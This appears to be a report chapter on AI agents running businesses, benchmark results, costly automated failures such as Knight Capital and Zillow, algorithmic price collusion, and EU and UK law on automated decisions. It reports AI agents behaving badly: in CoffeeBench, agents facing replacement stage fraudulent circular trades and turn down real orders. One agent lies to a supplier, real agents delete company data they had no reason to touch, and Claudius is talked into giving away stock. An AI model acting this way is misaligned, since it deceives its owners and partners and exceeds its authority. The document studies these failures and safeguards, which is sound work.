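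In customer service, the most promising change is to involve people sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest training the software to detect frustration earlier, or having some workers only supervise. These specialists might step in faster, but they would spend their days with angry customers, could lose their skill at ordinary cases, and would no longer produce the gain on other chats. Alibaba has not tested either change against its current arrangement, but it could do so by randomly varying how much frustration triggers an escalation.

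Planting errors and telling people which ones they missed might also help. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their programs had done. Participants then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They did about as many checks as before, but were better at recognising a defect when a check exposed one. The experiment had no group that got no feedback, so it is unclear how much of this improvement came from practice. The theory described earlier suggests paying a bonus for each planted error caught, but none of these experiments tested this.

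Planting errors is a better-established way to measure supervision. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI developers report the share of planted flaws that get past both their automated monitors and their human reviewers. An insurer could do the same with baggage claims and use the result in the expected-cost rule. If its reviewers caught 14% of errors instead of half, the accuracy above which reviews cost more than they save would fall from 95% to about 82%.

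## Can AI agents run a business on their own?

AI agents can now do most of the office work of a small shop, including finding suppliers, setting prices and hiring staff. But none of the best-documented real trials shows an agent making money without people to approve its purchases, correct its mistakes and do the physical work. In simulations, the best agents earn far more than simple ordering and pricing rules do, but many agents earn less than those rules.

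Running a business tests an agent differently from making a single type of decision, because early mistakes affect later decisions. An agent that buys too much stock in March has less money to spend in April, and one that forgets what it bought may order the same goods again.

### An office shop that lost money

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop had a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, named Claudius, chose products, set prices and answered customers on the office messaging service. Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves for an hourly fee and, without telling the agent, also acted as its wholesaler.

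Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, and it refused orders for dangerous items. But it ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also gave Anthropic's employees a 25% discount, although by one employee's estimate they were 99% of its customers. When the employee pointed this out, Claudius announced it would stop offering discounts, but offered them again within days.

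The strangest error began on 31 March, when Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning, it claimed that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It later returned to normal, and Anthropic never found out the cause.

### Why the shop improved

A later report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase that used newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Claude Sonnet 4.5. The shop expanded to New York and London and began to make money. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, it did not have a loss-making week from October 2025 onwards.

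Claudius became much better at setting prices that covered its costs, though it still sold branded hats at a 50% loss. Discounts fell by about 80% after Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive, but that figure overstates the improvement because refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The new agent refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many as it refused. Shared weaknesses make a second agent a poor check on the first, and Anthropic thinks these two had many of the same weaknesses because they ran on the same underlying model.

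Claudius was also still easy to persuade and often failed to take the law into account. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius had no authority to hire anyone, but it tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Another employee convinced it that a colleague had been elected the shop's chief executive. Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system. They talked it into giving away its entire stock, and the machine went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

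Nobody can tell which change made the shop profitable. Between the two phases, Anthropic and Andon Labs introduced newer models, a customer database, a record of what each item had cost, a web browser, two more agents and stricter instructions. Andon Labs also bought a laser engraver, which made it easier to sell the metal cubes at a profit, and the employees who shopped there grew tired of asking for discounts. Anthropic believes that requiring Claudius to research prices and delivery times before answering a request was one of the most useful changes, and that the chief executive agent may have done more harm than good. These are reasonable judgements by people who watched the shop run, but not measurements. To separate the effects, Anthropic could have run the old model with the new tools in one office and the new model with the old tools in another. A firm choosing between a better model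 and better stock records can't learn from Project Vend which would help more.

Only Claudius's pricing was automated. Anthropic deliberately gave the agent no way to pay suppliers, so that it had to check with a person before each purchase. The profits therefore also don't show that it could buy stock unattended.

### Trading with no sign-off

Anthropic removed that approval in another experiment, run in December 2025 and described in *Project Deal* (2026). Each of 69 employees had $100 and an agent that could sell their belongings and buy other people's. After an interview of less than ten minutes with each employee, the agents negotiated, and nobody could approve or stop a deal. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees handed over the goods. Most participants were satisfied, although one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

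Anthropic also ran three copies of the market without exchanging any goods. In two of these, it randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Across all four markets, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. Telling an agent to negotiate aggressively had no clear effect on the price.

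People with the weaker model didn't notice that they were worse off. Fairness ratings averaged 4.06 for Haiku's deals and 4.05 for Opus's, on a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Random assignment makes this experiment better evidence of the model's effect than anything in Project Vend. The results also suggest that a weak agent would be hard to supervise. A purchasing agent that pays 20% too much leaves no obvious error for a manager to find, because each deal looks reasonable by itself. The manager would have to compare the prices with what another agent or buyer could get. However, the participants were colleagues trading small items, and professional sellers would probably exploit a weak agent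 more.

### Real shops in 2026

Andon Labs has since opened larger businesses in which agents are supposed to make all the decisions. According to Fortune (2026), a lead agent acts as chief executive, and other agents under it handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics. People still do the physical work.

The company signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop, Andon Market, and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) lists a word game and several books about AI among the items Luna chose to stock. By August the shop had made sales but no profit, according to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026).

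The dismissal in that headline involved more human intervention than the wording suggests. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was still suitable. People at the company then reviewed this decision proposal and carried it out. Andon Labs legally employs all the staff and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends only on the agent's judgement.

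The company's café in Stockholm opened in mid-April 2026 with a budget of $21,000. Its agent, Mona, ran on Google's Gemini and arranged the electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and advertised for staff. Landymore (2026) reported in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that by 12 May the café had taken $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, some of it on setting up. Mona had bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. On some days Mona ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

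Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed Mona's limited context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. When the record of an old order dropped out of that window, Mona could no longer take it into account. An ordinary ordering program avoids this problem by looking up past orders in a database every time. Other purchases had nothing to do with memory. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes an Andon Labs post about Mona ordering 120 eggs for a café with no stove.

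The café was still losing money in November. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café has fewer than 10 purchases on most days, and that on many days running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in. A human manager might not have made it profitable either. If nine customers spend $7 each, the day's revenue is $63, which wouldn't pay one barista for a full day. Andon Labs has no similar café with a human manager, so nobody knows how much of the loss comes from Mona's decisions and how much from the location or the cost of the experiment.

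### Twenty simulated vending machines

In simulations, unlike in the real shops, researchers can compare agents by giving each one the same business. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year and has to deal with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would reach about $63,000, far more than the top models, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In a version where agents compete with each other, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance in August 2026, at $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The two amounts aren't directly comparable, because competing machines share customers.

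*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test based on six months of sales records from real machines. An agent starts with 40,000 yuan and manages 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days. It chooses from 1,372 products, sets the prices and orders stock for a shared warehouse, where goods arrive about three days later. Each visit to restock a machine from the warehouse costs 35 yuan. The agent sees what sells, but not how many customers left because the product they wanted was missing.

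The agents were measured against a program with fixed rules. It set stock levels with the critical ratio from the newsvendor problem, refilled the machines weekly, kept the products that sold and tried small price changes. The table shows each agent's average over three runs. The model costs are rough figures calculated from the paper's results.

| Who ran the machines | Final assets (yuan) | Shelf space filled | Score for product choice | Cost of the model |
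|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,350 | 89% | 0.99 | $240 |
| Fixed rules | 210,970 | 65% | 1.03 | – |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,430 | 61% | 0.82 | $15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133,920 | 82% | 0.62 | $3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,040 | 32% | 0.50 | $20 |
| Kimi K3 | 91,520 | 42% | 0.66 | $27 |

GPT-6.1 Sol finished with 98,380 yuan (47%) more than the rules and beat them in all three of its runs. The other four agents made money but finished with less than the rules in all 12 of their runs.

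All four chose worse products than the rules did, and they also lost money in different ways. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted almost no stock and set the best prices for the goods it had, but its machines were completely empty about a quarter of the time, sometimes while suitable products sat in the warehouse. DeepSeek kept its machines stocked but spent too much on storage and visits. In one run, it paid 35 yuan to add four items to a machine that had earned 5 yuan in gross profit since the previous day's visit. Kimi K3 once ordered 80 more units of a product that hadn't sold for weeks, when it already had 2,158 in the warehouse.

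The agents didn't reliably learn from such mistakes. GLM once tried to ship more units of a product than the warehouse held, corrected the order, and made the same error five days later. In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly near the end than near the beginning, though changes in the weather and holidays may partly explain this.

Shi and colleagues also rank the models by asset growth per dollar spent on the model. DeepSeek ranks first and GPT-6.1 Sol last. This ranking is misleading for a firm with 20 machines. GPT-6.1 Sol cost the equivalent of less than 2,000 yuan and finished with about 175,000 yuan more than DeepSeek. Running DeepSeek 80 times wouldn't make up the difference, because the firm would still have only 20 machines.

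### A simulated coffee business

The vending machine agents didn't have to negotiate with anyone. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), the agent under test runs a coffee roaster for 90 simulated days. It buys beans from two farms, sells roasted coffee to two retailers, and competes with another roaster. The other five firms all run on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and try to maximise their own profits. Every firm starts with $7,000. The gross margin in the table is the share of revenue left after paying for the goods sold.

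| Who ran the roaster | Net income | Gross margin | Cost of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $15,925 | 52% | $42 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $14,369 | 40% | $116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5,577 | 24% | $156 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $5,040 | 29% | $34 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $3,559 | 28% | $60 |
| Fixed rules | $3,163 | 34% | – |
| GLM-5.3 | $2,644 | 23% | $38 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $2,471 | 18% | $2 |
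| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$210 | 8% | $20 |

Three models earned less on average than the fixed rules, but each result comes from only three runs. Income from the rules varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of $3,475, so small differences between a model and the rules could be due to chance. The gap between Sonnet and Astra could also be due to chance, but their lead over all the other models is much clearer.

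Both leaders charged high prices, but only Sonnet also bought its beans cheaply. It offered on average 15% less than the farms asked and ended up paying about $4 a kilogram, while the other models paid $5 to $7. The farms had only two roasters to sell to, so they had little bargaining power. The farms also ran on Sonnet, and human suppliers might not give in as easily.

Both leaders wrote programs to help them. Astra issued more than half of its commands through a trading program that accepted offers above a minimum price, paid bills and listed the remaining stock. At a lower reasoning effort setting, both leaders stopped writing programs and earned much less, though the lower effort may also have hurt their decisions in other ways.

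Sonnet's results suggest that one benchmark is not enough for choosing a model. It earned about five times as much as the fixed rules in the coffee business, but finished with half as much as the rules in the vending business. Bargaining was very valuable in the coffee simulation but impossible in the vending simulation, where the agent had to keep 20 machines stocked with the right products.

### What agents did to meet a sales target

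In the main coffee test, no tested roaster contacted its rival. Sugiura and colleagues then ran 30-day tests in which they told both roasters that the board would replace them if they missed a $20,000 revenue target. They also told the agents that profit was irrelevant and left them to decide how to reach the target. No model had reached this figure in 30 days without a target.

GPT-6 Astra ran one of the roasters in every test. When its rival was Claude Sonnet 5.5, Astra proposed on the first day that each sell the other 30 kilograms of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price, with payment due in 90 days. Each firm would record $30,000 of revenue, but they would have the same amount of coffee as before and owe each other the same sum. Auditors call this a circular trade. Sonnet had the same target but refused, because the revenue would have "no real economic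 substance".

Other rivals usually agreed. The table shows how many of three runs included a circular trade at an inflated price.

| Model running the rival roaster | Revenue target | Profit target, stock valued at purchase price | Profit target, stock valued at market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

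A circular trade can also inflate profit. In one run with a profit target of $8,000, two Astra agents each sold the other a kilogram of unroasted coffee for $12,000, though a kilogram had cost about $7. Each recorded a profit of nearly $12,000, because the kilogram it had bought counted as stock worth $12,000 until it was used. One of them then turned down real orders from retailers to avoid roasting that kilogram.

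Valuing leftover stock at market prices made these trades mostly pointless, and they became rare. Near the end of the run, the two Astra agents instead stopped selling specialty coffee to retailers and sold it to each other at the highest price the valuation allowed.

Adding one sentence to the instructions, either a warning about an audit or a ban on fraud, stopped the trades at inflated prices. The agents then pursued the target legitimately, for example by selling coffee below cost. This still loses money, so a firm also needs a better target. The original instructions were unusually bad because they told the agents that only the target mattered. The tests therefore show what some agents will do with a poor objective and a willing partner, but not how often this would happen in an ordinary firm.

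### What carries over to real firms

Demand in a simulation follows a formula, even when the agent can't see it. In a check against real records, AutoVend's formula reproduced total sales to within 0.7%, but its weekly figures for individual machines were off by about 47% of sales on average. Shi and colleagues chose the effect of prices on demand themselves and did not test it against the records, so the findings on product choice are more reliable than those on pricing. Every simulated machine also has a reasonable supply of customers, while the Stockholm café may have too few.

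Physical work is also simpler in a simulation, where a visit costs 35 yuan and the worker does exactly what the agent asks. Real workers can arrive late, but they can also correct the agent. When Mona suggested cooking eggs in a high-speed oven, the baristas pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. A real shop may therefore do better than it would if its workers followed every instruction from the agent.

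AutoVend also has no customers or suppliers who lie, whereas much of Claudius's trouble came from people who wanted free goods. An agent that manages stock well could still lose money if anyone can message it and ask for a discount. A firm could prevent many of these losses by setting prices in ordinary software instead of letting the agent change them. Agents may also lie. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that, in one simulation, Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that it had a cheaper offer.

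The cost of running the model matters most to very small businesses. If an agent costs $50 a day to read messages and place orders, it uses up all the revenue of a shop that sells $50 a day, but only 1% of the revenue of one that sells $5,000.

The real shops began with models that are now old, and neither AutoVend nor CoffeeBench tested the strongest public models of December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Some of these would probably beat the fixed rules, since GPT-6.1 Sol already beats them easily in the vending business. But higher profits wouldn't show that an agent is honest. GPT-6 Astra, which proposed the circular trades, earned almost as much as Claude Sonnet 5.5 in the coffee business.

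## How have automated business decisions failed?

The two most expensive failures described here began with ordinary mistakes. One company left a software update incomplete, and another kept price adjustments in place for too long. The losses grew because the companies repeated these mistakes across thousands of transactions before they stopped. Pricing algorithms can also fail by making money for the firm at its customers' expense, and AI agents have destroyed company data that they had no reason to touch.

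### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, it lost more than $460 million because a program kept buying and selling shares for customers whose orders it had already completed. The program followed fixed rules and used no AI, but nobody approved its individual trades. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates stockbrokers, describes the failure step by step in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

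The program split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It contained an old feature that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That feature used a counter to determine when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't check whether the old feature still worked. The move had broken it, but this caused no harm while the feature was switched off.

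In July 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace the old feature and reused the setting that had once switched that feature on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and Knight didn't require a second person to check. When the first orders of the new type arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth, the setting switched on the old feature, which kept trading because it couldn't detect that the orders were complete.

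Knight's program turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes. The company ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and would have to buy back.

Knight had some warning before the market opened. Its systems sent staff 97 emails that named the old feature, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit couldn't stop orders, and the monitoring screen didn't display it. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic limit would have stopped the trading almost at once.

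Knight's staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working, which switched on the old feature there too. Undoing a recent update is a reasonable response to a sudden fault, but disconnecting the program from the market would have worked whatever the cause. Knight had no procedure that told staff when to disconnect it.

Knight had also missed an earlier chance to improve its controls. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could send wrong orders. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, its first under the rule that requires brokers to control such risks.

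### Zillow's house purchases

Zillow, a US property website, began buying houses in 2018 through a service called Zillow Offers. It renovated and resold each house, aiming to come within 2% of breaking even on average. To make an offer, it had to forecast what the house would sell for months later.

Zillow's house price forecasts were wrong in both directions. The company made 5.76% per house in the second quarter of 2021, but by November it expected to lose 5% to 7% per house in the fourth quarter (Zillow, 2021). At that year's average selling price of $387,600, this is a change from a gain of about $22,000 per house to a loss of between $19,000 and $27,000.

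Zillow says in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), a court filing, that it adjusted its pricing to avoid offering too little while house prices were rising at an unprecedented rate. When price growth slowed dramatically in the summer of 2021, the company says, the adjustments pushed its offers above what the houses would later sell for.

Correcting for past errors can easily make new decisions worse when results arrive months after decisions. Suppose a firm's model predicts that prices will rise by 2% before resale, and they rise by 6%. The firm's offers were about 4% too low, so it adds 4% to new ones. If prices then stop rising while the model still predicts a 2% rise, the new offers will be about 6% too high, compared with 2% without the correction.

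Originally, a pricing expert at Zillow adjusted the algorithm's estimate before the company made an offer. According to shareholders who sued the company, Zillow dropped this step in some markets in February 2021. They also allege that when Zillow fell behind on its purchasing targets, it raised offers by an average of 4% to 8%, above the prices suggested by both the algorithm and the pricing analysts. *Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2022), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, sets out these claims, which the court had to treat as true at that stage. A later order, *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024), also describes the increases.

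Both sides agree that people changed the algorithm's prices but disagree about why. If the shareholders are right, managers overrode the software and their own experts to buy more houses. Zillow Offers would then be a poor example of an algorithm acting without human control, but it would still show how quickly a company can apply one bad adjustment to thousands of purchases.

Errors on individual houses only partly cancel out, because owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high. A wrong forecast for the whole market affects every house in the same direction, like the faulty exchange-rate table in the earlier insurance example.

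Zillow also bought houses faster than it could sell them, buying 9,680 in the third quarter of 2021 and selling 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). A shortage of renovation capacity slowed its sales, so it held more houses when the market weakened. It reduced the recorded value of its houses by $304 million that quarter, or about $31,000 for each house it bought in that period. The reduction for the whole year was $407.9 million, according to Zillow's *Form 10-K*.

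In November 2021, Zillow announced that it would close the service and cut about a quarter of its workforce (Zillow, 2021). The company has since agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle a shareholder lawsuit, subject to court approval (Bishop, 2026).

### Pricing algorithms that stop competing

A pricing system can do what its owner asked and still harm customers. In algorithmic collusion, for example, independent pricing algorithms learn to charge more than they would under normal competition. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) traces the idea to around 2015.

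Here is an invented example with two petrol stations on the same road. Each day, each station charges either a high or a low price, and its profit depends on both choices:

| | Rival charges the high price | Rival charges the low price |
|---|---|---|
| Station charges the high price | €1,000 | €200 |
| Station charges the low price | €1,400 | €600 |

On any single day, a station earns more by charging the low price, whatever its rival does. Competition should therefore lead both stations to charge the low price and earn €600 each.

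But suppose both stations use reinforcement learning systems that take recent prices into account. One system tries the low price for a day and earns €1,400. The other responds with two days of low prices, which earns it more than the €200 it would get by keeping its price high. After that, both return to the high price. Over the three days, the first system earns €2,600 instead of the €3,000 it would have earned by leaving its price alone. It learns not to undercut, although nobody programmed the retaliation and the systems never communicated.

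Calvano and colleagues demonstrated this kind of reward and punishment in simulations in 2020, according to *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026). Learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds. A petrol station that changed its price every hour would need decades to learn this, unless its software had first trained in a simulation.

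Algorithms can also reach high prices by mistake. If both stations happen to test the high price on the same days, each will record profits of €1,000 at the high price and €600 at the low one. Each station's algorithm will then favour the high price, having never recorded the €1,400 that a station earns by undercutting the other. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) identifies statistical mistakes as one of two routes to high prices, along with learned retaliation. It also describes types of algorithm that provably reach competitive prices, so the outcome depends partly on the software that firms choose.

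Some of the best evidence from a real market that pricing software can learn to coordinate comes from German petrol stations. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a 2024 study of places with two competing stations. Profit margins rose after both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This pattern is consistent with learned coordination and hard to explain by the software making each station more efficient. However, the researchers had to infer which stations used the software from sudden changes in their pricing.

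Sellers may coordinate prices even when only one uses an algorithm. *Who Leads and Who Collects* also cites Brown and MacKay, who found that prices can rise for all sellers when only some adopt faster pricing technology. A slower seller has little reason to cut its price if a faster rival will match the cut immediately.

If competing landlords all give one supplier their confidential data, its pricing software can coordinate their rents without having to learn how. The US Justice Department sued RealPage, a supplier of rent-setting software, in 2024. In November 2025, it proposed a settlement that would stop the software from using competitors' current confidential data to recommend rents. California and New York passed laws on shared pricing algorithms in 2025, and a bill in Congress would restrict communication between algorithms.

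In a 2016 case, the EU's Court of Justice applied ordinary competition law to a shared booking system that had capped the discounts Lithuanian travel agencies could offer. It held that agencies that knew about the cap and didn't object could be presumed to have colluded. The law is harder to apply when two separate systems learn to keep prices high, because it generally requires an agreement.

### AI agents that deleted company data

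An AI agent with enough access can also do damage by taking an action that nobody requested. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that in April 2026 an agent in the programming tool Cursor deleted a company's database in nine seconds. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) names the company as PocketOS and says that the agent came across a key to the company's systems during a routine task. The company also lost its backups.

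In a similar incident in October, an AI agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a whole season of a Swedish reality competition (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The agent had access to the production server, and the backup failed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

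These accounts come from news sites and a blog, so the causes are less certain than in Knight's case. In both incidents, the agents seem to have had far more access than they needed. Giving an agent an account without permission to delete anything is safer than telling it not to.

Nobody knows how common such incidents are. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved, but calculating how often agents fail would also require a count of all the tasks they performed. Cyera also sells security software, so it may benefit from drawing attention to these failures.

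### Which safeguards would have helped?

Most of these failures have a matching safeguard that companies already use elsewhere:

| Cause | Example | Safeguard | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Knight's program traded while staff looked for the fault | A spending limit that halts trading automatically | Trading stops within seconds |
| The same error in every case | Zillow raised its offers in all its markets | Staged introduction, starting in a few markets | Fewer overpriced houses |
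| Conditions unlike the past | Growth in house prices suddenly slowed | A limit on the number of unsold houses | A smaller loss, but slower growth in good times |
| A goal that omits something | Pricing systems pursue profit and ignore the harm to customers | A maximum margin, and a ban on using rivals' confidential data | Less risk of coordinated prices |
| Feedback from the system's own actions | Knight's trades moved the prices at which it was trading | A halt when the firm's share of trading in a stock gets too high | Smaller price movements |
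| Actions that are hard to reverse | Agents deleted data | Backups that the agent can't reach, and a delay before deletion | Recent work lost at most |

Knight's trades had a large effect on the market. In 37 stocks, they made up more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%. The program had a price limit, but it didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as all 212 of the orders involved did.

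Introducing a system in stages works only if the system makes real decisions at each stage. Knight installed its new code in stages over several days, but the servers received no orders of the new type until 1 August. If Knight had first sent one small order through each server, with a strict limit on trading, it would probably have found the faulty server at little cost.

A limit on unsold houses would have reduced Zillow's loss even with the same forecasts. If Zillow had bought only as many houses in the third quarter as it sold, and overpaid by the same average amount, it would have lost about $95 million instead of $304 million. An automatic pause could have helped even earlier. Zillow's gain of 5.76% in the second quarter was already far outside its target range of plus or minus 2%, which showed that its forecasts were unreliable while the errors were still profitable.

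A company has less reason to guard against coordinated pricing than against other failures, because it profits from the higher prices. The agents in the CoffeeBench simulation also met their target, but they did it through circular trades that the firm's owners wouldn't have wanted. Owners may be happy with high prices, so regulators have to look for coordinated pricing themselves.

### Are people any safer?

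People can make equally expensive mistakes. In 2005, a trader at the Japanese broker Mizuho Securities meant to sell one share for ¥610,000 but offered 610,000 shares for ¥1 each. The mistake cost the firm about ¥40 billion, or more than $300 million. An automatic check on the size or price of the order could have prevented it.

No reliable figures compare how often people and software cause losses on this scale. In the override experiments described earlier, which involved everyday decisions, people sometimes improved on the software and sometimes did worse. People are also inconsistent. When Daniel Kahneman and colleagues asked underwriters at an insurance company to price the same cases, two underwriters' prices typically differed by about 55%.

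Inconsistency is costly, but it offers some protection against the kind of loss Zillow suffered. If 50 buyers price houses independently, some will overpay and others will offer too little, and a manager who compares their offers may notice that something is wrong. She cannot make that comparison with a single pricing system. The protection also disappears if the buyers all follow the same market forecast or management tells all of them to raise their offers.

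## What does the law require when no person decides?

No general law requires a person to approve a company's decisions. A shop can let software order its oat milk, bid for advertising space or plan delivery routes, and none of the rules on automated decisions will apply. Those rules protect individuals from decisions about them, mostly on credit, work, housing, insurance and health care. Most decisions that software carries out alone are internal and remain subject only to ordinary law, such as contract and competition law, and to special rules for some industries, like those Knight Capital broke.

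The rules don't apply to Zalando's discounts because every customer sees the same price. They might apply to a shop that used personal data to set a different price for each customer, if the price meant that a customer couldn't afford something important.

### European data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018. It covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's own example is the automatic refusal of an online loan application. The EU's Court of Justice treats the article as a prohibition, so it protects applicants even if they don't object.

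A firm can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, the firm must let the person obtain human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled on who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender decided. The court held in case C-634/21 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. On SCHUFA's view, nobody could have given her a proper explanation, because the lender didn't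 know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to tell her. Such agencies usually have no contract with the applicant, so under the ruling they need her explicit consent or a law that authorises the scoring.

The court ruled on explanations in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to learn, in a form she could understand, which of her data Dun & Bradstreet had used and how. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be. For example, a lender could tell an applicant that it would have approved the loan if her monthly income had been €300 higher. The lender can check this with the earlier test, by resubmitting the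 application with only the income changed. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording it, partly to clarify that a firm can call automation "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) said that the member states' first compromise text appeared to drop this change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that member states had agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize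 negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that negotiations between the EU institutions would follow. The 2018 wording applies until those negotiations produce a new law.

### The AI Act and platform work

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" uses, which include screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. A developer must design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The firm that uses it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties don't require a person to approve each case, so supervision by exception can satisfy them.

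*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

If a developer put a system on the market before the deadline, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. The regulation's preamble extends this to further copies of the same model. A bank could therefore start using a credit-scoring system in 2029 without these duties if the developer first sold that model in 2026 and hasn't significantly changed its design. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply. Every firm that uses AI already has a milder duty to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, though it doesn't have to guarantee any particular level.

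The Platform Work Directive goes further for people who get work through an app, such as couriers and drivers. Only a human being may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can also demand an explanation of such a decision and request a review, and the platform must answer that request within two weeks. The platform's reviewers must have the authority to override the system, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. In a country that missed the deadline, a worker generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company.

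### The United Kingdom

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but has since changed the default from prohibition to permission. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026, a firm can generally make significant decisions by software alone on almost any lawful ground for using personal data. These grounds include the firm's legitimate interests, as long as the individual's interests don't outweigh them. The older, stricter approach remains for sensitive data.

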